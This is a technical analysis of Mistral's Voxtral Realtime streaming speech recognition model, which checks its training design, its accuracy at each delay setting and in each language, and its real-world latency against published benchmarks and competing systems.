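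Mistral could also have used separate matrices for input and output, as it did in the larger Ministral models. *Ministral 3* explains that the 3B version shares one matrix because the token vectors would otherwise take up too large a share of a small model's parameters. With 131,072 tokens and 3,072 numbers per token, a second matrix would have added about 403 million parameters, while the z-loss adds none.

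The explanation fits the design well, but there is little published evidence for it. Liu and colleagues report what they observed but do not compare error rates with and without the penalty. Takagi and colleagues adopted z-loss in two of their three recognisers because of Mistral's report and did not test its effect either.

### One marker for each group of words

Mistral also compared using a single [W] for words that share a step with using a [W] before every word. The paper again shows only training curves for three FLEURS languages, in which grouping words under one [W] does clearly better.

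Liu and colleagues say that grouping preserves what the decoder learned from ordinary text. That can be only part of the explanation, because even in the grouped version, [P] or [W] usually comes between neighbouring words.

Measurements by Takagi and colleagues also raise doubts about how much of the decoder's ability to model text survives speech training. They tested their decoder on plain text before and after this training, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token. On English audiobook transcripts, the original text model scored 59, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 59 equally likely tokens. After speech training with a marker before words, it scored 229,000.

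Much of that increase came from the decoder predicting a waiting token or a marker where the text had a word. When the researchers excluded those special tokens from the calculation, perplexity was still about 50,000. Removing the marker from training lowered it only to 47,000, so speech training had made the decoder useless as a plain text model with or without the marker.

That result suggests that grouping protects the decoder's original abilities less than Mistral's explanation implies. The gain in accuracy may have another cause, such as the extra step that each additional [W] takes up. The decoder's knowledge of language may still have helped with transcription, since the test gave it text without sound, which it never received during speech training. The tested model was also much smaller than Voxtral Realtime.

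### Silence before the audio

The third comparison, of different amounts of silence before the audio, needed no new training. These are the average error rates in *Voxtral Realtime* at a delay of 480 milliseconds:

| Silence | Short English recordings | Long English recordings | FLEURS | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.10% | 10.98% | 9.06% | 16.03% |
| 16 frames (1.28 s) | 8.53% | 7.93% | 8.87% | 15.12% |
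| 32 frames (2.56 s) | 8.47% | 7.73% | 8.72% | 15.24% |

On long recordings, 32 frames of silence reduced errors by almost a third, and nearly all of that improvement came from the first 16 frames. The next 16 made the result slightly worse on Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers.

Mistral's suggested explanation is that the extra positions give the attention layers somewhere harmless to put excess weight. If that is right, accuracy could fall later in a three-hour meeting, because the silence drops out of the decoder's window after about 11 minutes. Two of the four sets of long recordings would not reveal this, because they consist of earnings calls that Mistral cut into ten-minute pieces, short enough for the silence to stay in the window.

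### The limits of a fixed schedule

Mistral's targets train the decoder to always wait for the full delay. Zheng argues that this wastes time, because many words are easy to identify well before the delay ends. Building better targets by hand would require knowing the best moment for every word in advance.

Zheng instead used reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own output. For each recording, the model produced several transcripts. Training then made the choices in the better ones more likely. Each transcript earned a score for accuracy and lost a little for delay. The slowest in a group lost only as much as it would for one extra percentage point of word error rate. Before this stage, Zheng also gave the model more training with ordinary targets, which helps to separate the effect of the new method from the effect of more data. The average word error rates on eight English test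 sets were:

| Target delay | Released model | After more ordinary training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 12.67% | 10.91% | 8.76% |
| 240 ms | 9.57% | 9.14% | 8.18% |
| 480 ms | 8.31% | 8.24% | 7.84% |
| 960 ms | 7.77% | 7.75% | 7.66% |

At the 480-millisecond setting, more ordinary training barely helped, but reinforcement learning reduced errors and cut the median delay from 1.17 seconds to 1.04. Although the reinforcement learning used only this setting, the largest gain came at 80 milliseconds. The decoder's learning at one delay carried over to the others, which is further evidence that the delay settings share most of their processing.

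It is less clear that the fixed schedule was the main problem. At 80 milliseconds, the median delay only fell from 0.77 seconds to 0.74, so the model became more accurate without writing much earlier. Ordinary training always supplies the correct earlier text, whereas reinforcement learning makes the decoder continue from its own words, including its mistakes, as it does in live use. This difference could account for some of the gain. Zheng does not report a run without the delay penalty, which would help separate the two effects. The experiment also covered only English, so the effect on the other 12 languages is unknown.

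### What Mistral has not disclosed

Mistral's paper describes the method in some detail but gives little information about the data. Liu and colleagues do not give the sources of the recordings, the total number of hours or the share of each language, or explain who or what produced the transcripts and word times. They also omit the number of updates, the computing power and the strength of the z-loss penalty. Without the number of updates, the batch size is not enough to calculate how many hours of audio were processed in training. A run of 1,000 updates would process 370,000 hours and a run of 10,000 would process 3.7 million, possibly with many repeats.

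Kyutai was much more open about its recogniser. Zeghidour and colleagues report using 2.5 million hours of publicly available audio in English and French, with transcripts written by Whisper. The first stage took 1.6 million updates on 48 Nvidia H100 processors. They then trained the model on 24,000 hours of audio with checked transcripts, taken from public collections that they list.

Their results show why the origin of the transcripts matters. The version of Whisper that wrote Kyutai's transcripts had an average word error rate of 8.1% on short English recordings. The new model's rate was 7.1% after training on those transcripts and 6.4% after the stage with checked ones. A recogniser can make fewer errors than the system that wrote its training transcripts, but better transcripts still help. Mistral has not said which kind of transcript it used to train Voxtral Realtime.

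The missing information also makes the test results harder to interpret. FLEURS and Common Voice both have public training sections, and Mistral does not say whether it used them. A model trained on them has an advantage on the matching tests that it may not have on a customer's phone calls. Further training on disclosed data does not remove this uncertainty. Zheng lists all twelve collections used in the English experiment, about 175,000 hours of audio before filtering, but that model still starts from weights that Mistral trained on undisclosed data.

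## How accurate is it at each delay and in each language?

Voxtral Realtime has an average word error rate of 8.72% on FLEURS at Mistral's recommended delay of 480 milliseconds. The rate rises to 12.60% at 160 milliseconds and falls to 6.73% at 2,400 milliseconds. The offline Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 has a rate of 5.90%. Mistral ran these tests itself, and they support its accuracy claims fairly well for English but much less well for most of the other 12 languages.

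### What the tests contain

*FLEURS* (Conneau, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes the test set, which was built from about 2,000 English Wikipedia sentences and human translations of them into 101 languages. Three native speakers recorded each sentence, and reviewers threw out recordings that did not match the text. The test section has 350 sentences per language, and its speakers do not appear in the training section. Because the sentences are the same in every language, FLEURS is convenient for comparing languages.

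In the average for Common Voice, the sentences read by volunteers, Mistral leaves out Arabic because every model it tested scores above 45% there.

The short English recordings come from ten collections:

- audiobooks (LibriSpeech, in an easier and a harder part)
- speeches in the European Parliament (VoxPopuli)
- telephone calls (Switchboard and CallHome)
- talks (TED-LIUM)
- company earnings calls (SPGISpeech and Earnings-22)
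- sentences read in noisy places (CHiME-4)
- a mixture of sources (GigaSpeech)

The long English recordings are whole TED talks, clips from a late-night television show (Meanwhile) and earnings calls from two collections. Mistral shortened the calls to fit them into a request to commercial services, according to *Voxtral* (Liu, Ehrenberg, Lo and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the company's first speech models.

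Each average gives its languages or collections equal weight, so 13 extra points in a single language raise the FLEURS average by one point.

FLEURS and Common Voice contain only read speech, without the hesitations and interruptions of a conversation. At a delay of 480 milliseconds, Voxtral Realtime has an error rate of 4.90% on English FLEURS, compared with 11.90% on Switchboard and 13.59% on CallHome, which are both collections of English conversations. Mistral has not published results on conversations in the other 12 languages, but they will probably be clearly worse than the FLEURS figures.

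### How much a longer delay helps

These are the averages for all four groups of tests, with two offline models for comparison:

| Model and delay | FLEURS | Common Voice | Short English | Long English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Realtime, 160 ms | 12.60% | – | – | – |
| Voxtral Realtime, 240 ms | 10.80% | 19.22% | 9.95% | 9.29% |
| Voxtral Realtime, 480 ms | 8.72% | 15.24% | 8.47% | 7.73% |
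| Voxtral Realtime, 960 ms | 7.70% | 11.99% | 7.94% | 7.13% |
| Voxtral Realtime, 2,400 ms | 6.73% | 10.47% | 7.72% | 6.93% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | 5.90% | 8.07% | 7.27% | 7.11% |
| Whisper | 8.23% | 14.25% | 8.39% | 7.97% |

The figures come from *Voxtral Realtime*, except the 160-millisecond row, which appears only in Mistral's model card and in pages that repeat it, such as vLLM's *mistralai/Voxtral-Mini-4B-Realtime-2602*. Mistral has not published an error rate for 80 milliseconds, the shortest setting.

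Longer delays improve accuracy, but each added millisecond helps less. On FLEURS, raising the delay from 160 to 240 milliseconds lowers the error rate by 1.8 points. Going to 480 milliseconds lowers it by another 2.1, going to 960 by another 1.0, and going to 2,400 by another 1.0. Mistral calls 480 milliseconds the "sweet spot" in its model card, which is reasonable for FLEURS and for English. On Common Voice, however, doubling the delay to 960 milliseconds removes another 3.3 points, more than a fifth of the errors, so it is worth trying if an extra half second is acceptable.

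In English, increasing the delay beyond 960 milliseconds improves accuracy little. The average error rate for short recordings falls by only 0.2 points, and on four of the ten collections the error rate rises slightly, for example from 10.51% to 10.60% on GigaSpeech. Increases this small are probably due to chance. Mistral gives no margins of error, but on FLEURS a gap of 0.05 points is only about ten words per language. This rough estimate assumes 20 words a sentence and the maximum of 1,050 test recordings per language (350 sentences, each recorded up to three times), which makes 21,000 words.

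Noise is a much bigger problem. On CHiME-4, Voxtral Realtime has an error rate of 15.00% at 480 milliseconds, compared with 10.42% for V2 and 10.88% for Whisper. Even at 2,400 milliseconds, its error rate is still higher than theirs, at 12.18%. A likely reason is that a recogniser relies more on the surrounding words when noise covers part of a word, and a live model has fewer surrounding words to use.

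The model card has its own table for short English recordings, but the column headings look wrong. The table lists V2 at 10.39% under "CHiME-4", but the paper gives that as V2's rate on GigaSpeech. V2's figure under "GigaSpeech" is the paper's rate on VoxPopuli. The card also gives Voxtral Realtime lower error rates at a delay of 480 milliseconds than the paper does. The largest difference is on CHiME-4, where the card appears to give 12.41%. Mistral does not explain the differences. The paper's figures are safer to use because they cover all ten collections and four delays.

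### Results in each language

The FLEURS results by language are below. Chinese and Japanese have character error rates, and the other languages have word error rates.

| Language | 160 ms | 240 ms | 480 ms | 960 ms | 2,400 ms | V2 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 24.33% | 23.95% | 22.53% | 20.32% | 14.71% | 13.54% | 15.44% |
| Chinese | 17.67% | 13.84% | 10.45% | 8.99% | 8.48% | 7.30% | 7.94% |
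| Dutch | 11.39% | 9.23% | 7.07% | 6.76% | 5.91% | 4.78% | 5.87% |
| English | 6.46% | 5.91% | 4.90% | 4.34% | 4.05% | 3.32% | 4.00% |
| French | 9.75% | 8.00% | 6.42% | 5.68% | 5.23% | 4.32% | 5.55% |
| German | 9.50% | 8.15% | 6.19% | 4.87% | 4.15% | 3.54% | 5.46% |
| Hindi | 15.28% | 14.26% | 12.88% | 11.82% | 10.73% | 10.33% | 28.87% |
| Italian | 5.59% | 4.41% | 3.27% | 2.46% | 2.37% | 2.17% | 2.71% |
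| Japanese | 19.17% | 15.17% | 9.59% | 6.80% | 5.50% | 4.14% | 4.97% |
| Korean | 19.81% | 17.56% | 15.74% | 14.90% | 14.30% | 12.29% | 14.30% |
| Portuguese | 10.01% | 7.51% | 5.03% | 4.57% | 3.93% | 3.56% | 3.90% |
| Russian | 9.53% | 7.87% | 6.02% | 5.56% | 5.41% | 4.75% | 5.13% |
| Spanish | 5.34% | 4.59% | 3.31% | 2.98% | 2.71% | 2.63% | 2.81% |

Short delays reduce accuracy most in Japanese, Arabic and Chinese. Cutting the delay from 2,400 milliseconds to 160 raises the error rate by 13.7 points in Japanese, 9.6 in Arabic and 9.2 in Chinese, but only 2.4 in English and 2.6 in Spanish.

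The three languages need different delays, though. At 480 milliseconds, Japanese and Chinese get at least 70% of the improvement they get at the longest delay. Arabic gets only 19%, and more than half of its improvement comes between 960 and 2,400 milliseconds. The recommended setting is therefore a poor compromise for Arabic.

#### Possible reasons for the differences

Mistral does not explain these patterns. Homophones, words that sound the same, like "to" and "two" in English, may partly explain the results for Chinese and Japanese. Conneau and colleagues note that these languages have many homophones, which makes it hard to choose the right character from the sound alone. In Japanese, *kikai* can mean "machine" (機械) or "opportunity" (機会), and the verb that shows which is meant comes afterwards. With a short delay, the model has to choose before it receives the verb.

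Korean fits this explanation. It also has many homophones, but its alphabet writes words largely as they sound, so homophones are often spelled the same. Korean's error rate rises by 39% from the longest delay to 160 milliseconds, the smallest relative increase of all 13 languages, while the Japanese rate more than triples.

The training targets could also contribute, though this is a guess. The target delay runs from the end of a word, but written Chinese and Japanese do not mark where words end, and Mistral does not say how it divided the text. If it treated every character as a word, the model would often have to write the first character of a longer word while the speaker was still saying the rest.

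It is harder to explain why the model needs more than a second of later sound for Arabic. Arabic attaches articles, some prepositions and pronouns to neighbouring words, so a mistake in one small part makes the whole word wrong. That might explain a high error rate, but not the need for a longer delay. On Common Voice, the Arabic error rate is even slightly higher at 2,400 milliseconds (50.35%) than at 480 (48.64%). With about half the words counted as wrong, spelling differences between the reference transcripts and the model's output may affect the error rate more than the delay does.

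Delay affects Chinese accuracy even more on Common Voice than on FLEURS. Voxtral Realtime's character error rate on Common Voice is 43.93% at 240 milliseconds, 32.92% at the recommended 480 and 17.00% at 2,400, compared with 9.04% for V2.

#### Comparing one language with another

The Korean and Japanese error rates in the table are not directly comparable, because Korean is scored by word and Japanese by character. One wrong character makes a whole Korean word wrong, but counts as a single character error in Japanese. Conneau and colleagues also point out that transcribers use spaces irregularly in Korean. If the model leaves out the space between two correct words, they are scored as one wrong word and one missing word. This may be why even V2 scores 12.29%. Mistral has since switched to character error rates for Korean in the FLEURS chart of *Voxtral 3*, its October 2026 announcement of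 the successor family.

### Is it within 1–2% of the offline model?

On FLEURS, the average gap to V2 at 480 milliseconds is larger than the 1–2% that Mistral AI announced:

8.72% − 5.90% = 2.82 points

The live model's error rate is within two points of V2's in only five of the 13 languages: Spanish (0.7), Italian (1.1), Russian (1.3), Portuguese (1.5) and English (1.6). The gap is 2.1 points in French, 5.5 in Japanese and 9.0 in Arabic. The live model's average error rate is 48% higher than V2's.

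The announcement also reports an error rate of about 4% for V2 on the "top-10 languages" in FLEURS, without naming them. V2 averages 4.05% when Arabic, Korean and Hindi, its three worst languages, are left out, so these may be the three that Mistral dropped. Voxtral Realtime averages 6.23% on the remaining ten languages at 480 milliseconds, 2.2 points higher than V2.

The claim holds for the English collections, where the gap is 1.2 points on short recordings and 0.6 points on long ones. The gap on Common Voice is 7.2 points.

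### Is it on par with Whisper?

*Voxtral Realtime* describes the model as "on par with Whisper" at a 480-millisecond delay in its abstract, but uses the more cautious "approaches" in its results section. The Whisper version appears to be large-v3, since *Voxtral* lists the same error rates under that name.

The FLEURS averages are close, at 8.72% for Voxtral Realtime and 8.23% for Whisper. But Whisper has the lower error rate in 12 of the 13 languages, and the averages are close only because it does so badly in Hindi. The effect is easy to calculate from the sums of the language scores:

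| | Voxtral Realtime, 480 ms | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 languages | 113.40 ÷ 13 = 8.72% | 106.95 ÷ 13 = 8.23% |
| Hindi | 12.88% | 28.87% |
| The other 12 | 100.52 ÷ 12 = 8.38% | 78.08 ÷ 12 = 6.51% |

Without Hindi, the gap grows from 0.5 points to 1.9. Handy, a dictation program whose developers tested a compressed version of Voxtral Realtime, also lists Whisper large-v3 as ahead in 12 of 13 languages.

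Faulty scoring may partly explain Whisper's poor Hindi score. *What is lost in Normalization* (2024) shows that Whisper's own software for standardising text before scoring damages Hindi by replacing vowel signs with spaces, which breaks words apart. Mistral does not say which software it used, so the exact Hindi figures are somewhat uncertain.

Whisper's weakness in Hindi is probably real. *Emilia2* (2026), a paper about a speech dataset, cites results from another Hindi test, Vaani, where Whisper large-v3 has an error rate of 26.8% and a much smaller specialist model has 13.2%. Voxtral Realtime's lead over Whisper in Hindi is a good reason to choose it for Hindi, but not for Dutch or Japanese.

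A longer delay narrows the gap in the other languages. At 960 milliseconds, Voxtral Realtime has the better overall average, 7.70%, but Whisper is still ahead in ten languages. At 2,400 milliseconds, their averages are about equal even without Hindi, at 6.40% for Voxtral Realtime and 6.51% for Whisper. On FLEURS, Voxtral Realtime therefore needs a target delay well over 480 milliseconds to match Whisper in most languages.

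The results on Common Voice are similar. Voxtral Realtime averages 15.24% at a delay of 480 milliseconds, and Whisper averages 14.25%. Without Hindi, the averages are 15.1% and 11.3%. Voxtral Realtime does better than Whisper in Hindi, English and Arabic, though the averages exclude Arabic.

"On par" is a fair description of the English results. On short recordings, the average error rate is 8.47% for Voxtral Realtime and 8.39% for Whisper, and each model is ahead on five of the ten collections. For example, Voxtral Realtime does better on both sets of phone calls and on the parliamentary speeches, while Whisper does better on audiobooks and noisy recordings. On long recordings, Voxtral Realtime is ahead on three of the four collections and on average (7.73% against 7.97%).

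### Does it match V2 at 2.4 seconds?

Mistral says in its announcement that Voxtral Realtime "matches" V2 at a delay of 2.4 seconds. On long English recordings, it is slightly ahead at that delay, with an error rate of 6.93% against V2's 7.11%, and it is already almost level at 960 milliseconds, with 7.13%. On short English recordings, it is still 0.45 percentage points behind V2 at 2.4 seconds.

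On FLEURS, Voxtral Realtime's error rate is 0.83 percentage points higher than V2's, which means 14% more errors. V2 is more accurate in all 13 languages, by less than 0.1 points in Spanish and by 2.0 in Korean. The paper describes the same result as "within 1%", which is more accurate than "matches" if it means percentage points.

The difference is larger on Common Voice, where V2's error rate averages 8.07% and Voxtral Realtime's averages 10.47%, or 30% more errors. In Chinese, Voxtral Realtime's error rate is almost twice V2's.

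In the multilingual tables, V2 has a lower error rate than Voxtral Realtime in every language at every delay, although Voxtral Realtime does beat Whisper in some languages. Mistral's researchers therefore overstate the multilingual results in the paper's introduction, where they write that at higher delays the model matches or surpasses offline systems such as V2 on several English and multilingual tests. The claim is correct for English.

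### How it compared with other live systems in February 2026

Mistral tested two commercial services, Scribe v2 Realtime from ElevenLabs and GPT-4o mini Transcribe from OpenAI. It also tested open models from Kyutai and Nvidia:

| System | Stated delay | Short English | Long English | FLEURS | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Realtime | 480 ms | 8.47% | 7.73% | 8.72% | 15.24% |
| Voxtral Realtime | 960 ms | 7.94% | 7.13% | 7.70% | 11.99% |
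| Scribe v2 Realtime | – | 7.33% | 7.43% | 8.34% | 20.85% |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | – | 7.93% | 7.97% | 7.95% | 12.85% |
| Kyutai, 1 billion parameters | 500 ms | 12.26% | 13.83% | – | – |
| Kyutai, 2.6 billion parameters | 2,500 ms | 8.11% | 7.72% | – | – |
| Nemotron Streaming (Nvidia) | 560 ms | 9.59% | 14.29% | – | – |
| Nemotron Streaming (Nvidia) | 1,120 ms | 9.41% | 13.02% | – | – |

#### Commercial services

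At 480 milliseconds, both services are more accurate than Voxtral Realtime on FLEURS and on short English recordings. At 960 milliseconds, Voxtral Realtime has the lowest error rate of the three in every column except short English, where Scribe has the lowest.

As with Whisper, a few languages have a large effect on the averages. Scribe has a lower error rate than Voxtral Realtime at a 480-millisecond delay in ten of the 13 FLEURS languages, but its average is only 0.4 points lower, mainly because its error rate in Chinese is 16.82%. GPT-4o mini Transcribe is ahead of Voxtral Realtime in eight languages but also does poorly in Chinese, with an error rate of 15.43%. Voxtral Realtime is clearly the most accurate of the three in Chinese.

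Scribe's error rate on Common Voice is strangely high. In German it is 16.60%, compared with 4.31% on FLEURS. In *Voxtral*, Mistral reported only 3.52% for the offline version of Scribe on German Common Voice. The live service may handle very short recordings poorly, or the way Mistral sent them may have caused errors. *Voxtral Realtime* does not discuss the discrepancy, so the Common Voice column is weak evidence against Scribe.

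#### Why the delays of the services are missing

Mistral's researchers say they left the table's delay column blank for the two services because the services define delay differently and the delay depends on the audio. Voxtral Realtime's target delay is a fixed minimum wait after the end of each word. A service might instead release text when the speaker pauses, so the first word of a six-second sentence would appear after about six seconds and the last word almost immediately.

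A fair comparison of the systems would require measuring the time from the end of each spoken word to the arrival of its final text, over the same network. Voxtral Realtime had the better average accuracy on FLEURS at 960 milliseconds, but without such measurements it is unclear whether Scribe was faster or slower.

#### Open models

Kyutai counts its delay from the start of a word, so it is fairer to compare its 500-millisecond setting with Voxtral Realtime at 240 milliseconds than at 480. Voxtral Realtime is still much more accurate at 240 milliseconds, with error rates of 9.95% on short English recordings and 9.29% on long ones, but it has more than four times as many parameters. Kyutai's larger model, at 2,500 milliseconds, is about as accurate on long recordings as Voxtral Realtime at 480.

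Nemotron Streaming transcribes only English. On the long earnings calls, its error rates are above 20% at its shorter delay, compared with 10% to 12% for Voxtral Realtime at 480 milliseconds. Nemotron does better on English Common Voice, with an error rate of 12.33% at 560 milliseconds, compared with 15.18% for Voxtral Realtime at 480. This result is an exception to Mistral's statement that its model "substantially outperforms" open streaming models in every group of tests.

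#### Why these figures age quickly

Companies can change a commercial service without changing its name. Mistral reported an error rate of 17.31% for GPT-4o mini Transcribe on Switchboard in *Voxtral*, from July 2025, and 11.15% in the 2026 paper. Whisper's score on the same test is identical in both papers, so the scoring probably did not change. OpenAI may have improved the model, or Mistral may have used a different interface.

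Results from other laboratories cannot fill the gaps in the table, because scoring methods differ too much. Mistral gives Whisper large-v3 a character error rate of 7.94% on Chinese FLEURS, while figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, reprinted in *Emilia2*, put it at 4.09%. The two laboratories nearly agree on Whisper's English error rate (4.00% and 4.08%). In Korean, the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives 2.57% for one of Qwen's own models, while Mistral gives 12.29% for V2. Most of that difference probably comes from counting characters instead of words.

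Mistral's own newer FLEURS average also cannot be compared directly with Voxtral Realtime's 8.72%. Mistral AI's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, from December 2026, describes new software for standardising multilingual text before scoring, and its main FLEURS average covers 45 languages.

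## What does "under 200 milliseconds" mean in practice?

Mistral's "under 200 milliseconds" refers to the target delay, the time the model waits after a word ends before it may start writing that word. The user waits longer because the model needs further steps to write the word, and the computer and network add time. At a setting of 160 milliseconds, a three-token word will probably be complete between half a second and a second after the speaker finishes saying it.

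Mistral AI blurs the difference in its launch announcement. It twice describes the latency or delay as "configurable down to sub-200ms", which is accurate for the target delay. But it also offers developers of voice agents "sub-200ms transcription latency", which sounds like the wait for the text. vLLM makes a similar mistake in its guide to running the model, where it calls a delay of under 500 milliseconds "end-to-end".

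### Which delays can a user choose?

Only two of the 16 permitted settings, 80 and 160 milliseconds, are below 200. The full set is every multiple of 80 from 80 to 1,200, plus 2,400. Mistral has not published an error rate for 80 milliseconds, so its claim effectively rests on 160, where the model makes far more errors than at 480. The introduction to Mistral's model card gives the range as 240 milliseconds to 2.4 seconds, which leaves out both settings below 200.

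The operator of a vLLM server changes the delay by editing `transcription_delay_ms` in `tekken.json`, a configuration file that comes with the model. The default is 480 milliseconds. Because the setting is stored in the model's files, offering two delays at once probably requires two servers.

API customers can set the delay for each session with the parameter `target_streaming_delay_ms`. The example in Mistral AI's instructions uses 1,000, but the open-weight version only permits multiples of 80. The API may round the value, but Mistral AI does not say whether it does, so a multiple of 80 is safer. LiveKit (2026), which makes software for voice applications, warns that a session's settings cannot change once audio has started. Its plugin has to reconnect to change the delay, and any text that is not yet final is lost.

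### What comes on top of the target delay

Four things add to the wait:

- **Filling the audio buffer.** The model processes sound in 80-millisecond frames, so a word that ends partway through a frame has to wait for the rest of it, 40 milliseconds on average.
- **Computing each step.** The encoder and decoder need time to process the frame after it arrives.
- **Writing the word.** The model first outputs the marker [W], then one token per step.
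- **The network.** With a remote server, the sound has to travel there and the text has to travel back.

The program that records the sound can make the first item much worse. Mistral's basic microphone example collects 480 milliseconds of sound before sending it, so six frames arrive together. The first frame has waited 400 milliseconds and the last has not waited, so the average added delay is 200 milliseconds, more than the 160-millisecond target delay. Mistral's more advanced example avoids this by sending 10 milliseconds of sound at a time. The sample program in vLLM's post on live input sends 4,096 bytes at a time, or 128 milliseconds of sound, which would add about 56 milliseconds on average with a live microphone.

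Computing adds little delay if each step takes less than 80 milliseconds. *Voxtral Realtime* explains that the server can process one frame while it collects the next, so only the last step's computing time adds to the wait for a word. If each step takes 100 milliseconds, a minute of speech takes 75 seconds to process, and the last words appear 15 seconds late.

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026), a study of live dictation, reports typical network round trips of 28 to 309 milliseconds from one machine to the systems tested. Some of the shortest times cover only the trip to a nearby relay server, so the full trip to the model takes longer. A model running on the user's own computer avoids this delay.

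### An estimate for one word

Suppose a speaker says "WebAssembly" and the model writes it in three tokens. The estimate below assumes that:

- the word ends halfway through a frame
- the decoder keeps exactly to its training schedule
- the recording program sends each frame as soon as it is full
- each step takes 40 milliseconds to compute
- the network round trip takes 50 milliseconds

The last two figures are round numbers for illustration, and both could easily be higher.

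| Part of the wait | 160 ms setting | 480 ms setting |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the frame in which the word ends | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Target delay | 160 ms | 480 ms |
| Extra step because [W] comes first | 80 ms | 80 ms |
| Extra steps for the second and third tokens | 160 ms | 160 ms |
| Computing the last step | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Network | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| **Estimated total** | **530 ms** | **850 ms** |

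The first piece of the word appears after about 370 milliseconds at the shorter setting and 690 at the longer one, and the last piece appears 160 milliseconds later.

At the 160-millisecond setting, the wait is at least 240 milliseconds, even with instant computing and no network delay, because of the extra step for [W]. At the 80-millisecond setting, a one-token word would take 160 to 240 milliseconds plus computing and network time, so some short words could appear in under 200 milliseconds. But that setting has a high error rate, even in English.

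### What measurements of the model show

The model is slower in practice than its training schedule. Zheng's median delays exceed the delay setting by about 0.69 seconds. Zheng did not test the 160-millisecond setting, but the same gap suggests a delay of about 0.85 seconds there. These figures count only the audio that the model has received when it finishes a word. Adding the same 90 milliseconds for computing and the network gives about 0.94 seconds at the 160-millisecond setting and 1.26 seconds at 480 milliseconds.

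Zheng averaged the delays of the correctly transcribed words within each recording, then compared recordings. At the 480-millisecond setting, a tenth of the recordings had an average delay above 1.33 seconds. The shortest setting did not reduce the longest average delays, since the slowest 5% of recordings averaged above 1.32 seconds at 80 milliseconds and above 1.23 seconds at 240.

It is not clear why the model is so far behind its schedule. At 480 milliseconds, even a three-token word should take only 0.76 seconds of audio time, but the measured median for words of all lengths is 1.17 seconds. Zheng's explanation is that the decoder sometimes delays its output and that later tokens may be needed to confirm that a word is complete. For example, "Web" could be a whole word until "As" follows it. If Zheng's timings include the wait for that confirmation, the letters may appear on the screen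 before the measured delay ends, in which case the user waits less than the figures suggest.

Mistral's training may have taught the decoder to hesitate, but that is unlikely to be the full explanation. When Zheng trained the model further on targets that start each word as soon as the target delay ends, without a [W], the median only fell to 1.15 seconds.

### How a voice agent knows that the speaker has finished

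A voice agent also has to decide when to answer, a task called end-of-turn detection. A caller who says "I'd like to change my booking" and pauses may be finished or may be looking for the date. The agent can't rely on the waiting token [P] alone, because the model outputs it both during pauses and in the middle of words.

The February model has no end-of-turn detection built in, according to LiveKit, although its successor does. A developer has to add three things:

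1. A voice activity detector, a small program that judges whether the incoming sound contains speech.
2. A rule for ending the turn, such as a fixed length of silence. A more elaborate rule could also consider whether the sentence sounds complete.
3. A command to flush the stream, which makes the model write any words it is still holding back.

The flush supplies the closing silence that the decoder needs. A fast computer can process this silence in less time than it would take to play, so the last words of a turn can appear sooner than the estimate for "WebAssembly" suggests, even at a long target delay.

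LiveKit's agent software and Pipecat, an open-source framework for voice agents, both detect the end of the turn and then flush the stream, so developers do not have to write all of this themselves. A developer who uses LiveKit's transcription plugin on its own has to either supply a detector or call the flush directly.

If the silence length is too short, the agent interrupts people who pause to think, but a longer one delays every answer.

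The detector should only decide when the turn ends, and the model should receive all the audio. Mansoor and colleagues tested this with Whisper on recordings of 107 people whispering. The word error rate was 11.5% when the detector only chose where to cut the audio, and 38.3% when it also dropped everything it classified as silence. They did not test Voxtral Realtime, but any recogniser would miss speech that the detector drops.

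### How long the final text takes

There are few measurements of response time, and they start the clock at different moments:

| Source | System | Start of the wait | End of the wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng | Voxtral Realtime, 480 ms setting | End of each word | Last token of the word, in audio time | Median 1.17 s |
| Pipecat | Mistral's API | Speaker stops | Final transcript | 1.89 s at the 99th percentile |
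| vr000m | Voxtral Realtime on an Apple computer | End of turn | Final transcript | About 0.16 s |
| Mansoor and colleagues | Eleven other systems | Program signals the end of the audio | Last message from the system | Medians of 0.31 to 0.76 s |

The Pipecat figure of 1.89 seconds is the default listed in *stt*, the reference page for Pipecat's Mistral service. It means that 99 out of 100 final transcripts should arrive within that time, so the typical wait is shorter. Pipecat's *STT latency tuning* explains that the built-in figures come from a benchmark with standardised audio samples and a detector that waits for 0.2 seconds of silence. An agent uses the figure to decide how long to wait for the text. If it is set too low, the agent may answer an incomplete sentence, and if it is too high, the agent pauses longer than necessary. Pipecat advises developers to measure their own setup because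 the result depends on the distance to the server and other conditions.

The only figure below 200 milliseconds comes from *Add Voxtral Realtime STT support via voxmlx* (vr000m, 2026), a developer's proposed addition to Pipecat's software. Timing probably starts after the detector reports the end of the turn, which would explain how the figure can be lower than the default delay of 480 milliseconds. By then, part of that delay has already passed, and the flush shortens the rest. If the detector needs 0.2 seconds of silence, the final text arrives about 0.36 seconds after the speaker stops. The figure comes from one developer running a local model, so it is weak evidence about other machines or Mistral's API.

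Mansoor and colleagues used a more careful method, but Voxtral Realtime was not among the eleven systems they tested. They played each recording at the speed of speech, signalled the end of the audio and timed the wait for the last message. The measured waits therefore exclude end-of-turn detection. They also varied by up to 320 milliseconds between repeat runs, so small differences between systems mean little.

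### Which delay suits which use?

There is little good evidence on how long people will wait. The engineers from Mistral, Meta and vLLM write in vLLM's post that voice-command users do not want to wait more than a second, but they cite no study. Gladia, which sells speech recognition, reports that callers to contact centres start to repeat themselves or talk over the agent when the delay exceeds 0.5 seconds. That limit has to cover the agent's whole response, including the language model and the synthetic voice. If it is right, vr000m's 0.36 seconds would leave only 0.14 seconds for everything else.

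Mistral recommends 480 milliseconds for **voice agents**, which is a sensible starting point. Lowering the delay to 160 saves less than the full 320 milliseconds, because the flush already speeds up the end of the turn. It removes four steps, or 160 milliseconds if each takes 40 to compute, and causes more transcription errors. Mansoor and colleagues found something similar with OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe. Changing its delay setting from "low" to "minimal" left the typical wait for the final text at about 0.75 seconds, but raised the word error rate on quiet English from 7.4% to 9.3%. A shorter delay is more useful if the agent starts preparing its answer while the caller is still speaking.

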